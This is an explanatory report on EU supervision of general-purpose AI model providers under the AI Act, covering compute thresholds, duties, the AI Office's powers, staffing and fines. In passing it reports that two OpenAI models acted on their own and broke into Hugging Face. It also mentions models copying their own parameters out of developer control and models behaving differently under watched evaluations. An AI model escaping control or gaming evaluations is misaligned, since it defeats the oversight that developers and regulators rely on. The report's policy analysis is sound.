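# Supervising general-purpose AI providers under EU law without full technical access

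## Who are the providers, and what does EU law ask of them?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter deals with the large models that such products are built on and the companies that supply them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules. To judge whether a company complies, the Office needs information about the company's models, nearly all of which is initially held by the company itself.

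### Which models the rules cover

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model"; "foundation model" is an older name for much the same thing. To meet the legal definition, a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other developers must be able to build it into many different products. A model becomes part of an AI system when a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model that writes its answers is the general-purpose AI model.

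A phrase like "a wide range" is hard to apply, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that estimate, a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

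The compute threshold is only a first test. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts weather is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold is still covered if it turns out to be broadly capable. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

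A second, higher threshold identifies models with systemic risk, by which the Act means the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, gives as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and problems in controlling a model that acts autonomously. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the other threshold. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were doing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its number of users or its access to tools. It can act on its own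 initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite being above this threshold, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with good safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to reduce.

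The Commission wants providers to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities: pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that the provider keeps private, including any samples it discards. The count excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute used to build a larger "parent" model when a developer distils a smaller model from it by training on its outputs. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability and a count well below 10^25 FLOP, in which case it can be classified as a systemic-risk model only by designation. The estimate may also be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

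### Who counts as a provider

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this definition and that the Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". This matters because most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there.

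The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The term covers offering a model through a programming interface, posting it for download, or making it available through a chatbot. It also covers internal use if the company needs the model to serve its customers. If a developer has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU and another firm brings it in anyway, that firm becomes the provider instead of the developer.

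Many firms take an existing model and train it further. According to the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider itself only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large today, so for now the duties stay mostly with the original developers.

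### The duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to every provider. Each must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep the documentation current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request (the required contents include the model's energy consumption);
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
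- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders refuse to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy. They must:

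- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These terms are broad enough that providers could do very different amounts of work to meet them. The Commission has clarified some of them. It treats a malfunction as a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of fundamental-rights law, or to serious harm to property or the environment. It also includes major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters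 out of the company's control.

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, and those outside the EU don't need a representative. The reasoning is that anyone can already examine a model whose parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public. Public parameters reveal little about the training data, however, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

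The Commission also defines "open-source" strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires companies with very many users to get a separate agreement, a clause Meta has put in licences for its Llama models. Many models that their makers call open would probably not qualify.

### The Code of Practice

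The Act provides for codes of practice that spell out its broad duties. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, with comments from about a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents its three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a standard template for the facts that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. Both are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk.

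The Code is voluntary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. The Act still binds all of them wherever they place models on the EU market.

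Signatories mostly gain a simpler relationship with the regulator. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Only a harmonised European standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies, so signing the Code does not create one. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

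A company that does not sign the Code must explain to the AI Office how it meets each duty, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, point by point. The guidelines warn that the company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will understand less of what the company is doing. How seriously companies need to take that warning depends on how many such requests the Office can handle.

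### How the rules came about

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for foundation models. It sorted AI by intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still considering the bill, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with a separate article on foundation models. That version went further on energy than the final law does. It would have required providers to use applicable standards to reduce energy consumption and to design their models so that consumption could be measured and logged. In December 2023, Parliament and the member states agreed on the present scheme, which has basic duties for all providers and further ones for models with systemic risk. The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August, as the legal scholar Nathalie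 Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

The duties for providers began to apply a year later, on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a Commission statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. On that reading, a 2026 update built on a base model released in early 2025 could still fall under the later date.

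For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission had no power to enforce them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Days before the powers took effect, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force. It gave the Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker also supplies the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes. The law did not change the 10^25 threshold.

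### Where the evidence is

Providers themselves produce the evidence that they comply with almost every duty on the list. A provider estimates its own training compute, and that estimate largely determines whether the stricter rules apply. It also chooses and runs the evaluations, writes the technical documentation, and keeps that documentation until the Office asks for it. Outsiders can read the published summary of training content, but without the data they have little to check it against. Cybersecurity is even harder for them to judge, at least until a security failure occurs.

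The Office has some independent sources of information. Anyone can send prompts to a released model and study the answers, and researchers can examine the parameters of an open one. Firms that build on a model may notice that its documentation is wrong, and the Act lets them complain. The Commission can also demand documents and access to models, and fine providers that don't comply, but it has to know enough to ask the right questions. None of these sources directly shows what a company found in its own tests before release or how it decided to respond.

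The problem is sharpest with incident reports, because the company usually learns of an incident first and may for a while be the only one that knows. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after acting on their own outside their test environment. Gao Ya (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Benifei is a legislator and may not have known what OpenAI had told the AI Office in private. His complaint also doesn't establish a breach, since Article 55 sets no deadline in days. But an outsider can hardly judge whether a report was late without knowing when the company's staff first understood what had happened,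 and the company holds that record.

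## What does the AI Office do, and is it equipped for the work?

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, and supervising model providers is only part of its job. According to the Commission, the Office also promotes AI in Europe, supports the national authorities that apply the rest of the Act, and works on the EU's international position. Its AI safety unit deals with the most capable models.

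### One provider, from notification to escalation

A company that plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP has a two-week deadline for notification, so the Office should know about the model well before the public does.

From then on the company deals with the Office's technical staff. The Commission has expected providers to work with them informally since August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. At this stage the Office collects information about the model, most importantly the technical documentation, the summary of training data and the company's own reports on the model's risks.

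The Office next holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's help site, describes them as a way to assess compliance, clear up questions and get providers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not explain how often the meetings take place, or what happens when a company promises a change and doesn't make it.

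If talks with the provider fail, the Office can use its formal powers. It can demand information, then access to the model for an evaluation, and then changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market, with the threat of fines at each step. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for access or changes. Unlike the technical compliance dialogue, this one has a basis in the law. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

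None of these steps is automatic. The Commission says it may use its powers where dialogue is "not sufficient", and it decides for itself when that is the case.

### Why the Office prefers to talk

The Commission calls dialogue its "first tool of choice" and has said it would, if anything, hold more of these talks after August 2026. It relies on dialogue partly because the Office had no other tool for a year.

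There is also a decent practical argument for informal dialogue with companies. A formal request has to specify the information it seeks, and the Office will struggle to ask for the right results if it doesn't know which tests a company ran. A conversation between engineers can establish that in an afternoon. The companies' duties are also vague. It is hard to say what "state-of-the-art" evaluation requires without comparing what several companies do, and the Office is one of the few bodies able to make that comparison. Companies can also challenge formal decisions in court, and Christoph thinks that early dialogues could get results "without years of litigation" if they produce real commitments.

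The best evidence against relying on dialogue comes from one of the Office's own officials, who said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official mentioned in particular the summary of training data, which every provider must publish anyway. Larger companies presumably train most of the models that worry the Office, so informal talks were working least well with the providers that mattered most. The Office could not yet fine anyone at the time, and these companies may have become more open since.

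A company also risks little by giving a poor answer in an informal meeting, because the Act's fines for incomplete or misleading information apply to formal requests. Informal meetings are private, so researchers and members of the European Parliament cannot tell whether the Office pressed a company hard or accepted its assurances.

Christoph proposes instead making formal requests routine by asking every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it is keeping its commitments. That would expose gaps before they become normal practice. It would also produce about twenty sets of answers that someone has to read and check, and it could lead companies to send every exchange through their lawyers. Some mixture of dialogue and formal requests seems sensible, and the Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining the power to do so. How much a company volunteers in a dialogue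 probably depends on whether it expects a formal request to follow.

### Why Brussels supervises, and not 27 capitals

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A model offered through a programming interface is the same in every member state, so 27 national investigations would largely repeat each other, and the authorities would compete for the few people able to evaluate the model. National governments have also been slow to prepare for their own share of the work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, cites delays in setting up national governance as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

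In data protection, 27 national authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Christoph describes the result as slow and fragmented, with some authorities criticised for thin resources and inconsistent decisions. Supervision by the Commission avoids this, but the Commission is a political body that also handles trade and industrial policy. Data-protection authorities are independent by law and don't have to weigh the economic and geopolitical effects of regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report from September 2026 that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

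A closer precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission itself enforces against the largest ones. Their duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still changed how seriously platforms took the law, though he offers no measurements to support this. He also notes that the DSA team started with more staff than the AI Office and with years of experience from competition cases, which the AI Office lacked.

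The two laws now overlap, since the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the teams enforcing each law link their risk assessments and work from a common matrix. But according to the Omnibus's recitals, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so each team may have only part of the Commission's information about ChatGPT.

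### Who advises the Office

The scientific panel is the body closest to the Office's technical work. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026, ten months after the providers' duties began to apply. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

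The scientific panel advises the Office on how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as carrying systemic risk. It can also send the Office a formal alert about such a risk, and the Office may appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. The panel can't demand anything from a provider or decide a case, but its members have already contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They did so after a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when it was still deciding the scope of its work on cyber risk, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

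Two other bodies, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, are less involved in individual cases and have no power over providers. Each member state has a seat on the Board, which coordinates how the Act is applied across the EU. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, and together they monitor whether signatories achieve the code's objectives. The Advisory Forum includes companies, civil society and academics. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists the Forum's subjects as standards, implementation problems and other broad matters. Several EU agencies, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA, have permanent seats on the Forum.

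The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, who guides its work alongside an adviser for international affairs, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The Office has also put out a tender for outside technical assistance on AI safety, part of which covers evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission.

All this gives the Office access to far more knowledge than its own staff have. But most of the panel's members have other jobs, and the Office's staff still have to read the documents, run the meetings and notice when an answer doesn't make sense.

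### What the Omnibus added, and what the member states trimmed

The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising some AI systems, which affects model providers because the largest of them sell products built on their own models. The Office alone now supervises an AI system if the system's provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, but generally not a chatbot that a travel agency builds on an OpenAI model. The Office also supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. These responsibilities and the Office's enforcement powers over models both began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

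For these systems, the Office has powers that the Act's provisions on models don't mention. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. The law limits the use of what it finds to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the same regulation sets the duties on models. On a plain reading, evidence from an inspection of ChatGPT could therefore support a case about the model underneath, although a company would probably contest that. In practice, the right of entry is limited because it applies only in the EU, and most of the largest developers are based elsewhere.

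The Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was simpler. It excluded only AI related to products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, and would have let the Commission define the Office's enforcement powers later, in a separate measure. The final law sets out those powers in detail and leaves more to national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament, like the member states, wanted law enforcement, borders, courts and finance to stay with national authorities.

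The clearest cut the member states made was to the Office's duty to act. Their first draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second draft only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, and the final law also uses "may". The second draft also let companies ignore a "simple request" for information, though they risk a fine if they reply misleadingly. It strengthened the Office in one respect, by giving it inspection powers comparable to those in competition law. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*, the position the member states settled on in March 2026 "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions".

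Discretion helps a small team, because a duty to pursue every reasonable suspicion could take up all its time. But it also means that the Office may not pursue a case. National authorities have a partial remedy. An authority with good reason to suspect that a company under the Office's supervision has broken the rules can send a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Leading developers now sometimes release a new flagship model in less time than that. The procedure also covers only systems, so a national authority can't use it for concerns about a model itself.

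### Staff and money

Some months before its powers took effect, the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a Polish member of the European Parliament. After Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking, the member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

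*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published on 28 July 2026, gave a lower figure for the unit that would use the new powers. The difference hardly matters and could come from the date of the count or from which posts were included. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40.

Whether 40 people is too few depends partly on how many companies they supervise. Even if the number of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP has grown from the handful there were in early 2025, the Office can probably assign several people to each. But those people have to cover everything from bioweapons to cybersecurity, and each company keeps releasing new models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that outside evaluators are even scarcer.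 The 160 figure covers only model supervision, so it is fairer to compare it with the 40 or so people in the safety unit, plus any staff elsewhere in the Office who work on the duties that apply to all providers, than with the Office's total headcount.

The obvious comparison for the AI Office is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no power to issue fines. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites Centre for Future Generations figures that put the institute's starting budget at £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. These figures don't show what either body spends now. The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Two departures are weak evidence, but they are consistent with both bodies recruiting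 from the same small pool and the institute having more money and fewer rules.

The Omnibus will put more strain on the staff. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving people from elsewhere. These posts are for supervising products and running a test environment for companies, so filling all 53 would not enlarge the team that examines models. Much of the extra work will come later, because most rules for high-risk systems now start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028. The Office can charge a company for the cost of investigating it only if the company has broken the rules.

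Criticism grew after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving field. The New York Times reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. Both accounts appeared within two months of the powers taking effect, which is early to judge a regulator by its results. The complaint about resources is older and better supported by the figures.

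Before August, the Commission declared that it had built the "structures and competencies" it needed. In the autumn, Commissioner Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. The Commission hasn't said how many people it thinks the job requires. The legislators tried to settle the matter in the Omnibus, which provides that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". But the same sentence begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still has to compete for the money in the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

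## What can the AI Office force a provider to hand over?

Three short articles in the European Commission's consolidated text set out the AI Office's formal powers over model providers. *Article 91* covers information, *Article 92* covers evaluations and *Article 93* covers corrective measures. *Article 101* sets the fines. These articles leave most of the procedure open, and the Commission filled it in with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

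On paper, the AI Office's powers cover almost everything a provider has, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. In practice, the conditions attached to those powers considerably narrow what it can obtain.

### Documents and answers

The lowest step is a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation providers must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel gives reasons and needs the information for its own work.

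Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline. A provider that needs more time has to apply for it, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider stays responsible for what they send.

The main limit is necessity, so the Commission can't use Article 91 out of general curiosity about a company's research plans. Internal test results and records of a release decision, though, would seem to fall within "additional information". It is less clear whether the Commission can make a provider create new evidence, for example by running a test. The power also applies only to the provider, so the Commission can't use it to question a cloud company that hosts the model or a contractor that tested it.

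According to Mätzler, the Office titled its first formal requests "Simple request for information". In one of the member states' drafts of the Omnibus, a "simple request" was one that a company could ignore. Article 91 has no optional requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so a provider that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a large risk.

### Access to the model

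The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and doesn't have to request information first. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its consent.

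A request for access must state its reasons as well as its purpose. The Act itself mentions access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's Implementing Regulation spells out what that can include:

- programming interfaces, the route by which most business customers use a model;
- "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define;
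- source code;
- the weights, which are enough to run or copy the model;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and modify.

The Commission can require "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can go further than that. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. A provider that gave evaluators a very slow connection, or capped them at a few hundred prompts a day, would probably break this rule.

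The regulation doesn't mention versions of a model without its safeguards. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) had asked the Commission to include them, because testing only the released version can hide what the underlying model can do. If a provider's own staff use such versions, employee-level access seems to cover them anyway, but the provider could argue that a version without safeguards isn't the model under evaluation.

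The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. Industry objected most to this power. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that without logs a provider can't verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe (2026), another technology industry association, added that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires.

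Which side is right seems to depend on the type of access. Evaluators who send prompts through an interface can steal little, and there is good reason to hide their prompts from the company. But if they work directly with the weights, the company's most valuable asset, a log may be the only evidence of a theft, so asking the company to turn off logging is riskier. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to treat these cases differently.

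### Who does the testing

The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It normally recruits experts through a call for expressions of interest, which it can use to build a standing list and then pick people without further competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. CCIA Europe objected to appointments from the panel, arguing that the Act doesn't give the panel this task. That objection is weak, because Article 92 expressly lets the Commission choose experts "including from the scientific panel".

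When checking an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers earlier evaluations the expert has done for it. None of these automatically rules an expert out. Every expert must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential, and maintain proper security. A provider can raise concerns about an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows the expert doesn't qualify.

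These rules are looser than those for medicines or food. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare five years of interests. Yet Uuk also proposed placing no restriction on past ties until August 2028, so that experts could come straight from AI companies. This suggests that qualified outsiders are hard to find, since an organisation that wants strict oversight probably wouldn't propose it otherwise.

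### Dialogue, commitments and recall

The Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making any of these formal requests. Before an access request, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk, so the Office can learn a fair amount without accessing the model. BSA wanted the dialogue to be compulsory, partly because it might make more intrusive access unnecessary, but the Commission kept it optional.

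Binding commitments have a narrower use than in competition law. Under Article 93, only the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer them, and only to reduce a systemic risk. On that wording, the Commission couldn't use them to settle a dispute over a training-data summary. If a provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen fine proceedings it had closed. But Article 101 doesn't list broken commitments among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might still have to prove the underlying breach.

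If dialogue fails or the Office skips it, the Commission can require measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can make a provider meet its basic duties under Article 53, appoint a representative in the EU, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. These measures are formally requests, but they are in effect orders because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

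The safety duties in Article 55 are missing from this scheme. If a company's own safety testing is poor, the Commission can fine it, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can order better safeguards. Oddly, the text sets no such precondition for taking the model off the market, though a court would presumably still want strong evidence that such a drastic step was necessary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Recalling an open model would do little about the copies already on other people's machines.

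The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention this power. The Commission can use it only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

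CCIA Europe argues that this is unlawful, because an implementing regulation can't create powers that its parent law doesn't contain. Uuk considers the power indispensable, since a faulty model can quickly affect every product built on it, and wanted it to continue after proceedings open. The legal objection looks serious, because Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", which is an odd basis for a power to block a product. In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order may mainly let it do so sooner. The first such order will probably be challenged in court.

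CCIA Europe also complained that providers have no right to be heard before an interim order. They may have that right under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's annotated copy, includes the recital that gives model providers the regulation's procedural rights where the AI Act's own are not enough.

### Fines

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

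The same ceiling applies whether a provider breaks its duties, refuses a required measure, denies access to its model, or fails to answer a request for information properly. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, belongs to Article 99, which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. Christoph mistakenly applies it to providers that withhold information or access.

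If the maximum fine for refusing to answer were lower than the maximum for other breaches, a provider could hide a serious breach by refusing to answer and accepting the smaller fine. A single maximum removes that option in principle. The actual fine still depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission may well treat a missing document as less grave than an unsafe model.

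A provider that refuses access has another advantage, because it may face one large fine instead of a penalty that grows every day. EU law often lets the Commission charge a company repeatedly until it complies, and Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in passing. But as Uuk pointed out, neither the Act nor the draft Implementing Regulation set out when the Commission could impose one or how much it could charge. The final text doesn't either.

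### The provider's defence

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. This minimum applies only to that response, so the Commission can set a shorter deadline for a request for information. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in competition cases, but the regulation provides neither.

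The provider can also see the Commission's file once it has received the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The Commission shows the unredacted file only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold particularly sensitive documents. It does not disclose its own internal papers or those of the scientific panel.

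These restrictions protect complainants less well than they protect other companies whose secrets may be in the file. A firm that volunteers documents for a case agrees that the Commission may give access to them under these rules, and the regulation has no specific rule that keeps a complainant's name confidential. Uuk had asked for such a rule because a firm that builds its product on a provider's model may fear losing access to the model.

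The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuous, from the day it stops. Any investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. The period pauses while the Court of Justice considers the Commission's decision. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

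### What changed between March and July

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of the draft, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Subject | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
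| Purpose of access | No explicit link between the type of access and the aim of the evaluation | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Each expert makes a declaration |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal way to raise them | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase deleted, but the list of reasons is still open-ended |
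| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | The same |

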